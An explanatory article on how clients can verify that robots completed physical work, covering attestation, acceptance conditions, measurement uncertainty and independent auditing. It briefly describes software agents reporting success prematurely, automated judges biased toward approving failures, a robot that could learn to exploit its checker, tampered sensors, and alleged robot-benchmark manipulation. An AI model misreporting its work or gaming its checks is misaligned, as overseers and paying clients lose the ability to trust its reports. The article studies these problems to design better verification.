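# Verifying physical work by autonomous agents: sensor access, trusted interfaces and attestation

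## What must be trusted before a machine's finished work can be accepted

Verifying physical work by autonomous agents means using measurements and records to establish that a robot or other self-directed machine has produced the result somebody ordered, such as a parcel on the right doorstep, a pump that no longer leaks, or a wall in the right place. The person who relies on the result is usually elsewhere while the work happens, so they have to judge it from data, most of which comes from the machine itself or the company that runs it. The subject borrows from two older fields, conformity assessment, which is the discipline behind test reports, inspections and certificates, and computer security, which provides ways to tell whether someone has altered a device or a file.

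Robots already do some of this work in heavy industry. OE Digital's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* describes ANYmal X, a legged robot for plants with explosive atmospheres. It uses thermal, visual, acoustic and gas sensors to look for leaks and worn equipment, and sends its findings to maintenance systems that can turn them into work orders. Its maker, the Swiss firm ANYbotics, claims more than 50 customers for its inspection system and over 120,000 autonomous inspections a month. Suppose a robot also repaired the leak.

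### One repair and the parties around it

A pump at a client's plant leaks at the shaft seal, which keeps fluid from escaping where the rotating shaft enters the casing. A robot isolates the pump from the line, replaces the seal, restarts the pump and reports success. The operator, the company that runs the robot and is responsible for it, asks for payment. Six parties have a stake in whether the report is true, and none of them has complete information about the repair.

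- The client ordered the repair. It knows that the pump leaked last week and what it agreed to pay for. Nobody from the client watched the job.
- The operator has the robot's logs: camera frames, joint torques, the order of the steps. It also has the strongest reason to want the answer to be yes.
- The manufacturer built the robot and knows which software and keys it left the factory with. It knows nothing about this pump.
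- The site owner, often but not always the client, controls the building, the network and the fixed instruments, such as the pressure transmitter on the discharge line. It may have months of process data and no wish to share them.
- The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and reports the result. It can be a person or a program, and it has only what the others hand over.
- The payer, perhaps an insurer or an escrow service holding the money, may see a single line: accepted or not accepted.

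The client and the payer are both relying parties, the usual term for whoever acts on the claim that the work is done. One company can hold several of these roles, and there is no harm in a client owning its own site. An operator that is also the verifier is a problem because it checks its own invoices. A post on a robotics forum, *Per-robot economic settlement for industrial ROS2 fleets*, describes a similar problem in which customers of robot fleets have only the operator's internal logs to go on, and the two sides reconcile records by hand and argue. The post was advertising a product to fix this, so it is weak evidence of how common the disputes are.

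### From the seal to the payment

The process from seal to payment has several stages, and each can fail while the others work. The appraisal stage depends on an acceptance condition, a measurable statement that must be true before the client accepts the work.

| Stage | In the pump job | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | The new seal holds the fluid, or it does not | Grit sits between the seal faces, and the pump weeps once it is warm |
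| Sensor | A gas detector near the shaft responds to escaping vapour | The detector stands upwind of the leak |
| Reading | Electronics turn the response into a number with a unit and a time | The calibration has drifted and the number comes out low |
| Stored record | Software files the number under this job and this pump | Somebody files a reading from the identical pump next door |
| Appraisal | The verifier compares the record with the acceptance condition | The condition covers the robot's steps and omits the leak |
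| Payment | The payer releases the money on the verifier's result | The payment software treats "report received" as "work accepted" |

Care at a later stage rarely corrects an earlier fault. A verifier can notice that two records contradict each other, but checking the files cannot correct for a detector that was not placed downwind. *PIER* (2026), a system that lets a robot act only when the required evidence is present, includes a checker that compares identifiers, coordinates, file sizes and digests across a run's files after the run. The paper describes these as integrity and consistency checks, "not evidence that the underlying measurements or outcome labels are true".

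A robot's own report that it has finished is weaker evidence than a sensor reading. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot fetching a book, where a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding the book. The skills Quartey trains generate movements along with estimates of conditions like "the book is held", and new observations update those estimates. He still classes them as predictions, not independent measurements of success. The same would apply to the repair robot's report that the seal is seated.

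*RODEO* (2026) describes a laboratory demonstration that runs from a robot's task through to payment. The robot disposes of an item as part of a cleaning task, in a room where a motion-capture system tracks positions. A log file records how the robot classified the item and its completion response. That file goes to an "oracle", a service that checks outside evidence for a blockchain. If the oracle validates the file, the robot receives 100 tokens from escrow. If the robot fails, the organisation that ordered the job gets its tokens back and keeps the log as an audit trail. The tokens have no value outside the experiment. The demonstration shows that the process works technically, but the evidence is a log submitted on behalf of the party seeking payment, so the payment is only as reliable as the checks the oracle can make on that log.

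Few agreed standards exist outside the laboratory. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a draft proposal about AI agents that hire one another, lists five steps that had no standard when it was written: holding payment in escrow, proving that the work was done, confirming delivery independently, releasing funds on that confirmation, and passing disputes to a human. The draft expired in September 2026.

### Why finished software is easier to check

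A client who buys a program can test it repeatedly on a copy, with inputs the supplier never saw, and then throw the copy away. The client can't test a repaired pump seal this way. Inspecting the seal faces requires taking the pump apart, which undoes the repair. Testing the seal under load means running the pump, with whatever is in the line, for as long as the test takes.

Software agents are no better at reporting on their own work. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate programs through their screens, starts from the observation that these agents often report success too early because they mistake sending a completion message for changing the application. The design therefore uses a separate verifier, which shares no working context with the agent and examines fresh screenshots. The verifier checks that the agent made the requested change, and that the requested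 state did not already exist. It also checks that the fields the agent was meant to leave alone still show the same values.

Both checks also apply in the plant. Without a reading from before the job, nobody can show that the robot's work stopped the leak. A dry shaft is also not enough if the robot bent the coolant line beside it. But the checks cost more in the plant, because a screenshot is nearly free and directly shows the thing being checked, whereas somebody has to buy, place, power and calibrate a leak detector.

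Starting over is also riskier with physical things. When a command to a robot times out, the effect may have happened anyway, and *ETA* (2026), a framework for agents that act in physical environments, has the system query the state or observe again before it does anything else. A stalled software test can usually just start afresh. A bolt that a robot tightens twice may stretch. (The contrast is one of degree: a program that has already sent a payment cannot start afresh either.)

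### Hashes, signatures, device keys and protected processors

So the client depends on records, and computer security offers four basic tools for protecting them.

A cryptographic hash is a function that condenses data of any length into a short string called the message digest. If somebody changes one digit of the leak reading, the digest changes too, and anyone who kept the original digest can detect the edit. But a digest alone doesn't show who computed it, so whoever edits the record can compute a new digest to match.

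A digital signature links a record to its signer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which applies to US federal agencies, the signer has a private key, which must stay secret for the signature to be trusted, and a public key, which anybody may have. To sign a record, the signer's software hashes it and feeds the digest and the private key into a signing algorithm. To check the signature, the recipient hashes the record again with the same function and tests the signature against the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which helps if a bill is disputed.

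A device key is a private key that belongs to one machine. It is better for the machine to generate the key itself and never release it. The manufacturer then signs the matching public key to vouch that the private key is held in genuine hardware. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn that if the factory generates the key elsewhere and copies it into the machine, anyone who obtains it on the way can forge evidence later. They add that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that in many cases even the owner must not be able to extract the keys. This matters for the pump job because the company that sends the invoice keeps the robot in its workshop overnight.

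A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can prove which code it runs. The small program that reads the gas detector and signs the number could run there, out of reach of the robot's main software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payment and verification infrastructure for software agents, says that a TEE attests to execution under a measured configuration, and that this rests on a hardware root of trust, a component that must be trusted because nothing beneath it can verify it. But in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, as Birkholz and colleagues note, so the time on a leak reading may be less trustworthy than the reading.

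If someone ties a plastic bag over the gas detector, the TEE still runs the right code, the key is still genuine, and the device produces a validly signed reading of zero. The signature does not show that the detector was at this pump, that it was in calibration, or that the pump was running under pressure when the detector took the reading. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a format for signed digital statements, includes the more general caution that being able to verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true.

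### Two meanings of "attestation"

The two parent fields use "attestation" to mean different things, so a client who hears that the repair robot is "fully attested" can easily assume the wrong meaning.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. The decision is based on a review of the tests or inspections. The object can be almost anything, including an installation, a process or a claim. For the pump, the statement would be that the new seal meets the agreed leak limit. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration if the operator issues it and a certification if an independent third party does, but has no special term for a statement by the client. The vocabulary also notes that the statement gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself,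 so a certificate does not settle who pays if the seal later fails.

In computing, an attestation is about a device. Birkholz and colleagues describe a process in which the device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party decides how far to trust the device. The evidence covers things like firmware, software and configuration, and the verifier typically compares it with reference values from the manufacturer. A device that passes is in a good state, "for some value of 'good'", as they put it. This process can be called "device attestation" to distinguish it from "conformity attestation".

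A robot can pass device attestation and still fail to fix the pump. Suppose its firmware matches the manufacturer's list, its signing program runs in a TEE and its key carries the manufacturer's endorsement, but there is still grit between the seal faces and the seal still leaks. The attestation evidence is accurate, but it doesn't reveal the fault because it covers only the robot, not the seal.

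Morrow and Sogomonian (2026), in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, describe a close relative of this case. A fully attested industrial control system carries out a configuration change, the service that depends on it fails to restart, and the party giving the orders receives a confirmation of success all the same, because the confirmation covers only the dispatch of the command. They propose an "execution receipt", a signed claim about what happened, tied to one particular request. It would fill a real gap, but only part of one. The outcome in the receipt is the outcome as the executing system asserts it. Comparing that with outside evidence is left to the relying party, and the draft concedes that this may not always be possible. (It is a proposal by two individuals, it expired in October 2026, and it has no standing as a standard.)

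Working from software payments, *SoK* reaches a stricter rule that proof of execution establishes conformity only when what is proved encodes the agreed acceptance condition. Proof that the robot ran its seal-replacement program correctly does not establish that the pump is dry, which is what the client ordered. Device attestation is still useful because an inspector cannot reliably certify the seal using a compromised gauge, but it only supports the conformity statement and cannot replace it.

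### Three preconditions

Schneier and Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that classical AI took trusted sensors, controlled environments and physical boundaries for granted, and that this "no longer holds true" for present-day agents. They say the layer through which an agent observes the world lacks authentication and integrity, and an opponent who controls the input does not need to attack the reasoning. Most of their examples concern language models reading hostile text on the web. They are less worried about physical observation, because tampering with it used to require being there in person. This offers the pump's owner little reassurance, because the operator is there in person and its robot takes the measurements.

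The client can reasonably accept the repair only if the client or its verifier can access the data, the interfaces the data cross are protected, and someone other than the worker vouches for the result.

Sensor access comes first because trusted interfaces and attestation are of no use without it. The client may have only a one-page summary, while the most informative readings are in the site owner's pressure transmitter or in a log format that only the manufacturer can decode. Those who hold the data sometimes have good reason not to share it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence can reveal, for instance, that a device runs weak firmware, which would help an attacker choose a target.

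A protected or trusted interface is a point where a reading passes from one component or party to the next, with safeguards that prevent changes there or at least reveal them. The pump job has one at every step from detector to payer. Protecting only one step does little. If a clerk retypes a signed reading into a spreadsheet, for example, the payer receives a typed number that the signature no longer protects.

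The evidence is strongest for requiring an outside check. *HATCH* (2026), a proposed benchmark for robot manipulation, rejects honor-system self-reporting because it "demonstrably breaks". It asks entrants for uncut video, complete sensor logs and the random seed that set the objects' positions, and adds occasional supervised events to calibrate the results submitted from home.

In an enforcement alert, EPA, the US environmental regulator, compared the valve leaks that 17 refineries reported with what its own investigators measured. The companies had monitored 170,717 valves and reported 2,266 leaks, an average rate of 1.3 percent. The investigators checked 47,526 valves and found 2,372 leaks, or 5.0 percent, nearly four times the reported rate. These figures alone do not show whether the companies were dishonest or hasty, since a technician who holds the probe too far from the valve also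 records no leak. The investigators may also have gone where they expected trouble. Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make the checks independent, because under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant who acts for the operator and under its control still counts as the operator checking its own work.

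## Writing acceptance conditions that sensors can decide

Before the client asks for sensor data or hires an inspector, it has to write down what the readings must show. Suppose the repaired pump needs a new base plate, and the client tells a robot to set four anchor bolts in the concrete floor with resin and "fix the bolts in place". Sensor readings can't establish whether the robot has followed that instruction, because the wording is too vague. Whether a bolt 5 mm from its position on the drawing is "in place" depends on how much play the holes in the base plate allow. "Fix" could mean that the bolt doesn't wobble, or that it holds two tonnes.

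Robot planning software needs a similar translation. Quartey describes planners that work with predicates, conditions that are either true or false, such as whether an object is on a surface. The predicate "bolt 3 is in place" is enough for planning, but the client also has to decide how to check whether it is true.

| What the condition must state | For one bolt |
|---|---|
| Quantity | East–west distance from the bolt's centre to its position on the drawing |
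| Place and time | At floor level, after the resin has cured and before the base plate goes on |
| Tolerance | At most 6 mm either way |
| Instrument | A surveying instrument with a current calibration certificate and a standard uncertainty of 1.5 mm |
| Decision rule | Accept readings up to 3.5 mm either way |
| Missing evidence | A missing reading, or one without a valid certificate, counts as "not shown", and somebody measures again |

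The time matters because a bolt can shift while the resin sets. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory jobs, includes how long a result must last in the job's intent rather than inferring it from a single frame.

The benchmark also tests each acceptance check before using it. A static check looks for errors in the written condition. Two further checks run the scene while nothing controls the robot, which can expose a condition that a motionless robot would meet. In an audit, the developers planted faults, including a rule that counted a part as dropped only at floor height. The static check rejected that rule before any simulation. A client can run a similar test on site by measuring a deliberately misplaced bolt. If the condition accepts that bolt, it needs rewriting.

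Writers can easily leave out the entry on missing evidence. *CoreSense* (2026) includes a strict version, tested on recordings of 40 real-robot episodes. The system proceeds only if a model judges both camera views normal with enough confidence. It escalates every other case and treats three invalid answers in a row as complete uncertainty. *ETA* excludes a trial from the success rate if it had an equipment fault of a kind registered in advance, but keeps the trial and its evidence on record. Without a rule like this, an operator could call every unfavorable reading a sensor fault and discard it.

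### Calibration and traceability

The standard uncertainty of a reading is the standard deviation of the values the bolt's true position could plausibly have, given that reading. If the sensor reads 5 mm with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 mm, and errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 68 percent probability that the true position is between 3.5 and 6.5 mm, and about a 95 percent probability that it is between 2 and 8 mm.

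Much of that figure comes from calibration, in which a laboratory compares the instrument with a more accurate reference and reports the error and its uncertainty. The reference needs calibrating too. A reading is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of these comparisons links it to a recognised reference, usually a national measurement standard. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. A digital calibration certificate gives the results in machine-readable form, so the verifier's software can look up the correction, uncertainty and date without anyone copying them from a PDF.

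Suppose the surveying instrument has fallen off its tripod and nobody has recalibrated it. It reports an error of 1 mm, with a valid signature, but if the fall shifted its readings by 7 mm, the bolt could be 8 mm out of position. Averaging a hundred readings wouldn't help, because each one contains the same shift.

The standard guide to such decisions is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the international body for legal metrology, and most people know it as JCGM 106. Its calculations assume that somebody has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects, meaning errors like that 7 mm shift. An uncalibrated instrument offers no correction to apply and no defensible uncertainty. Its readings can be perfectly authentic and still decide nothing, because the decision rules have nothing to work with. (An old certificate has a milder form of the same problem,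 since it describes the instrument on the day of the calibration.)

### Simple acceptance and guard bands

A decision rule is a written statement of how measurement uncertainty affects acceptance. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the UK accreditation body UKAS, has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore this uncertainty.

OIML starts from the conformance probability, the probability that the item really meets the requirement. For normal errors it is

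$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{T_U - y}{u}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{T_L - y}{u}\right)$$

where $y$ is the corrected reading, $u$ is the standard uncertainty, $T_L$ and $T_U$ are the lower and upper tolerance limits, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The limits for the bolt are −6 and +6 mm, and $u$ is 1.5 mm. For a reading of 5 mm, the first term is $\Phi(0.67)$, or about 0.75, and the second is practically zero. So the bolt has about a 25 percent chance of being out of tolerance.

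Simple acceptance, also called shared risk, accepts any reading inside the tolerance, so it passes this bolt. It would also pass a bolt that reads 6 mm, which has an even chance of being out of tolerance. The usual safeguard is to cap the uncertainty. In OIML's example, from the verification of measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty may be at most a third of the permitted error. The surveying instrument exceeds that limit, because twice its standard uncertainty of 1.5 mm is half of the 6 mm tolerance. The client would need an instrument with a standard uncertainty of 1 mm or less.

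A guard band moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. With a band of 3 mm, twice the standard uncertainty, the client accepts only readings up to 3 mm, where the chance of a bad bolt is about 2 percent. ISO 14253-1 once used this band by default. The current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), which ISO confirmed in 2023, sets a default conformance probability of 95 percent instead. Here that gives a guard band of 1.65 standard uncertainties, so the bolt passes at readings up to about 3.5 mm. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). The parties can agree on another probability in writing. The standard covers machined parts and measuring equipment, so a contract for bolts in a floor should adopt the rule explicitly.

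Stricter rules reject good work, and how much they reject depends on the robot. Suppose its placement errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 mm, so about 3 bolts in 1,000 are actually out of tolerance.

| Rule | Accepts readings up to | Chance of a bad bolt at that reading | Good bolts rejected, as a share of all bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 6.0 mm | 50% | 1.5% |
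| ISO 14253-1 default | 3.5 mm | 5% | 16% |
| Guard band of 3 mm | 3.0 mm | 2.3% | 23% |

The 3 mm band seems a poor choice for this robot. It cuts the bad bolts accepted from about 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100,000, but the operator has to remeasure or drill out nearly a quarter of the robot's work, almost all of it sound. A guard band is more worthwhile when more of the work is bad. In an example from OIML, a machine makes resistors of which 10 in 100 are out of tolerance. With a narrow guard band, about 1 of the 84 resistors accepted is bad, and 7 of the 16 rejected are good. A better instrument may cost less than accepting bad work or rejecting good work. If the client halves the standard uncertainty to 0.75 mm and keeps the ISO default, the good bolts rejected fall from 16 percent to about 2 percent.

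The 25 percent figure for the 5 mm reading assumes a flat prior, meaning no knowledge of the bolt's position before the measurement. If the client trusted the robot's record of 2 mm placement errors, the chance of a bad bolt given the same reading would be only about 1 percent, because a measurement error would be a more likely explanation. ISO 14253-1 leaves out such prior knowledge. That seems right for a disputed invoice, since the record would normally come from the operator.

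Under ISO 14253-1, the uncertainty also counts against whoever is trying to prove something. An operator who wants to show that the bolt is good needs a reading of 3.5 mm or less, while a client who wants to show that it is bad needs about 8.5 mm or more. Neither can prove its case with a reading in between, so the contract should specify who must prove what. Police are in the client's position in an OIML example about speeding. With a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit.

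All of this applies to one coordinate at a time, and four bolts with two horizontal coordinates each have eight. If all eight readings were exactly at the ISO limit and their errors were independent, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one coordinate was out of tolerance. A client who cares about the whole base plate should set the probability for all eight coordinates together.

### Results, process and side effects

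A bolt's position and strength are both conditions on the result, but no camera or surveying instrument can detect whether the resin has bonded. Pulling the bolt until it fails would measure its strength but destroy the work. OIML describes a similar case, in which a laboratory bursts a drinks container to measure its strength. The calculation gives a 99 percent probability that the container conformed before the test, but the container can no longer be used.

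Here the acceptance condition has to use process records in place of the result: the depth of the hole, whether the robot cleaned out the dust, how much resin it injected, and the temperature and time allowed for curing. Manufacturers call such steps "special processes". Relying on these records requires evidence that they predict strength, so somebody should have pulled sample bolts to failure in similar concrete, and the client should still load a few of the finished bolts to a safe fraction of their strength. Tightening torque is a less reliable indicator than it seems, because thread friction varies and the same torque can leave two bolts at different tensions.

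Where a sensor can observe the result, process records shouldn't replace the sensor's reading, but some process conditions are requirements in their own right. Quartey points out that a goal describing only the final state can leave out constraints on how the robot gets there, such as a region it must avoid. The plant has many such constraints, such as not cutting the steel reinforcement in the floor.

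Side effects need their own conditions, such as no new cracks around the holes and no damage to the cable conduit, checked with readings from before and after the job. *ETA* counts a robot trial as a success only if nobody physically intervened and no safety stop occurred. Intervention should matter a great deal to a client who is deciding whether to leave the robot alone next time, though a client who just wants the bolts installed may not mind if a technician nudged the robot's arm.

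### Automated checks and their error rates

Writing conditions by hand for every job is slow, and robotics researchers have built software that plans the checks. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes RobAuditor, which links the robot's execution traces to a structured vocabulary of objects, actions and known kinds of failure. When somebody asks whether a task succeeded, RobAuditor assembles a set of small checking programs to suit the context. These can query for facts they need, such as an object's diameter. RobAuditor combines their results into a yes or no, a confidence level, an explanation and, after a failure, possibly a recovery plan. The description mentions an application in sterility testing but gives no error rates. The design would help in choosing what to check, though its input is still the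 robot's own account of what happened.

*RoboAuto* (2026) separates the roles more sharply. One program writes the robot's task in stages, each of which prints its own pass or fail. An auditor model then judges every stage from video and is instructed not to read the first program's measurements. But the work happens in simulation, and the auditor also receives the simulator's pass or fail result for the whole task. No plant has such a signal, and if one did, the client could use it directly.

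*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test so far of automated judges on real robots. It tested whether 13 models that read images and text could tell if recorded robot attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures they identified correctly, so guessing earns 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on parts making contact. The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether a peg was fully seated, which is closer to the bolt problem. They tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous.

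Obvious remedies helped little. A majority vote of the three strongest models reached 0.78, and cropping the picture to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's average by 2.3 points. More reasoning effort did not remove the bias. Newer models may do better. The benchmark covers only robot arms at tables and leaves out force and sound recordings, which four of the sources have and which might well reveal contact that a camera misses.

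Detectors score much higher on data that resembles their training data. *Guardian* (2025) claims state-of-the-art results on three real-world benchmarks, including a new one of its own, but the model averaged 0.63 when Navasardyan and colleagues tested it. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on 268 new episodes from the same model of robot. On episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the probability that the detector ranks a random success above a random failure fell from 0.993 to 0.890. Chen's base model scored 0.900 on those episodes, so the specialised training didn't help there.

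Acceptance conditions that rely only on a robot's joint data can also pass failed work. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a robot that checked its success this way. Among the attempts it marked as successful, 47.6 percent of cube transfers between its arms and 31.8 percent of peg insertions had failed. Bedi deliberately disturbed the objects, so these are not field rates. A detector trained on joint speeds caught 65 percent of the false insertions, and one using a camera image caught 94 percent. Bedi calls the joint-data detection figures optimistic upper bounds because they depend on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensor noise would hide. The camera detector was also used under favorable conditions, with only one task and clean simulated images.

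Suppose a client uses such a model to approve invoices for 100 jobs, 10 of which failed. If the model is right 77 percent of the time on successes and failures alike, it accepts about 69 good jobs and 2 bad ones, and rejects 21 good ones. At 60 percent, it accepts 54 good jobs and 4 bad ones, and rejects 36 good ones. A model biased towards reporting success would reject fewer good jobs but accept more bad ones, and a robot that learned to exploit the model would get still more bad jobs accepted. Such a model is useful for deciding which jobs a person should check first. Before using it for acceptance, the client should test it on their own kind of job, with their own cameras and with failures included. They should keep using a calibrated instrument for anything with a tolerance in millimetres.

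## Choosing who measures and who vouches for the result

The party that measures the bolts' positions with a surveying instrument need not be the one that signs the required statement that they are within 6 mm. A pressure transmitter can produce readings but can't vouch for them, and an inspector can vouch for readings that a technician took. The contract should specify who measures and who vouches before the robot starts, because once the invoice has arrived each side will prefer whichever measurement favours it.

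Conformity assessment classifies checks by the checker's interest in the outcome. A first-party check is done by the supplier of the work. A second-party check is done by someone who will use the work, and a third-party check by someone independent of the supplier who has no interest in using it. For the pump, the checkers are the operator, the client and an outside inspector. The robot's own report is also a first-party check, because the operator runs the robot.

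| Who checks | Cost | Competence | Independence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker, by its own report | Almost nothing | Records every step, but only what its sensors cover | None | None of its own; the operator answers for it |
| The operator | Low; its people and tools are already there | High for the robot, usually good for the trade | None; it sends the invoice | Full, under the contract for the work |
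| The client | Staff time, perhaps an instrument | Varies; some clients hire a robot because they lack the skill | Free of the operator, but may gain by finding fault | Bears the loss if it accepts bad work |
| An independent inspector | Highest: a fee and often a visit | High within its own field | Depends on who hires and pays it | For careless inspection, often up to a cap in its terms |
| The site's own instruments | Low if they already exist | Good for the quantity the plant bought them to measure | Free of the operator, though not of the site owner | Usually none; the owner never promised the data for this |
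| Several parties jointly | The sum of the checks, plus coordination | Broad | Good if they measure separately | Unclear unless the contract names who answers |

The worker's report is best treated as a request for inspection. *Task-State Governance* takes this approach by giving software agents a separate verifier. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, agents using this design complied better with the user's requirements than ordinary agents did, but used more computation.

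The site's instruments are easy to overlook. The pressure transmitter on the discharge line may have months of readings from before the repair, and it was installed for reasons unrelated to this invoice. A seal that leaks a few drops a minute won't noticeably change the discharge pressure, though, so the readings can show that the pump works again but not that the leak has stopped.

A second check helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the operator's camera misses 10 percent of bad seals and the site's gas detector misses 20 percent. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same bad seal 2 percent of the time. If the misses share a cause, such as both checks being made before the pump had warmed up, the figure could be as high as 10 percent, and the second check would add nothing. Requiring a seal to pass both checks also rejects more good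 work. If each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of good seals and those errors are unrelated, the client will reject nearly 10 percent of good seals.

### What accreditation settles

A client who wants an outside inspector will probably look for one accredited to ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The standard covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation (ISO, 2026). Inspectors can check work against requirements in a contract as well as those in a standard or a law, so they can check the bolts against the client's own acceptance condition.

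The third edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move over from the 2012 edition, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The new edition replaces the old independence Types A, B and C with Type A, for bodies independent of the parties involved, and Type non-A, for the rest. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) explains that every body must be impartial, meaning that it judges without bias, but independence depends on the type. An operator's in-house inspection department can therefore be accredited, and a client who wants an independent body has to ask for Type A by name.

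Even Type A status does not settle who hires the inspector. The new edition defines the client as the "person or organization requesting inspection" (NATA, *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis*, 2026). If the operator orders the inspection of its own robot's work, it is the client, and the plant owner is only a reader of the report. According to CITA, the new edition also requires inspection bodies to analyse the risks from their liabilities, but this does not guarantee the plant owner compensation for a bad report, so the contract has to provide for it.

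### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires and pays the auditor comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit from an outside body, and the plants later studied chose and paid a private firm to do it. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed how auditors were hired and paid.

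Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. By lot, 240 stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
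- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made "back-checks": they returned unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on agreement with the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

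Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings in the old system falsely showed compliance.

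The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, though too many particulate readings still fell just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so it is hard to blame the old results on a few bad firms.

Average emissions also fell. The journal article reports a drop of 0.21 standard deviations, and *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, puts it at 28 percent. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept closure notices and power cuts mainly for extreme violations.

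Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else that changed then may have contributed to the jump. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results could weaken over time, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

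### From factory chimneys to machine work

Gujarat's auditors were certified outsiders, but their reports were unreliable while the plants they audited chose and paid them. An operator that hires the inspector who checks its robot's repair work recreates this arrangement. The client can avoid it by fixing the fee in advance and either choosing the inspector or drawing one at random from a list both sides have accepted. A bid below the cost of taking the measurements should count against the bidder.

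The operator can still fund the inspection. Under rules Gujarat adopted in 2015, plants pay a fixed price for the audit and software assigns the auditor at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant, according to J-PAL. The experiment didn't test these rules separately, so their effect could be smaller.

India has since written random assignment of auditors into national law. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest in the project. But the rules leave the fee and payment method, which were half of the problem in Gujarat, to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by the project's developer among an auditor's tasks, which is in tension with random assignment.

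Back-checks transfer less well because the evidence can change before the second inspection. A factory that pollutes today will probably still pollute in ten days, so a late reading is still informative. But a delivered parcel may be taken indoors within minutes, and a pump seal that leaks ten days after a repair may have been sound on the day. The pump's re-inspector therefore has to come quickly or look for traces that last.

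A private client also has less power than Gujarat's regulator, which could have a plant's electricity cut off. The client can withhold payment and perhaps sue. Random assignment needs enough firms to choose from, and 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment, but there may be only two within reach that can inspect a particular kind of pump. Finally, the auditors wanted further assignments. If a program judges photographs instead, the company that sells it and sets its thresholds has that incentive, so the client should ask who pays the company.

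### Robot benchmarks

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose robot-control programs on real robot arms in different laboratories. Volunteer evaluators choose the tasks, but the comparison is double-blind, so they shouldn't know whose program is moving the arm. In June 2026 Karl Pertsch, one of the maintainers, announced "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" in a statement that the site Backlist reposted as *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*.

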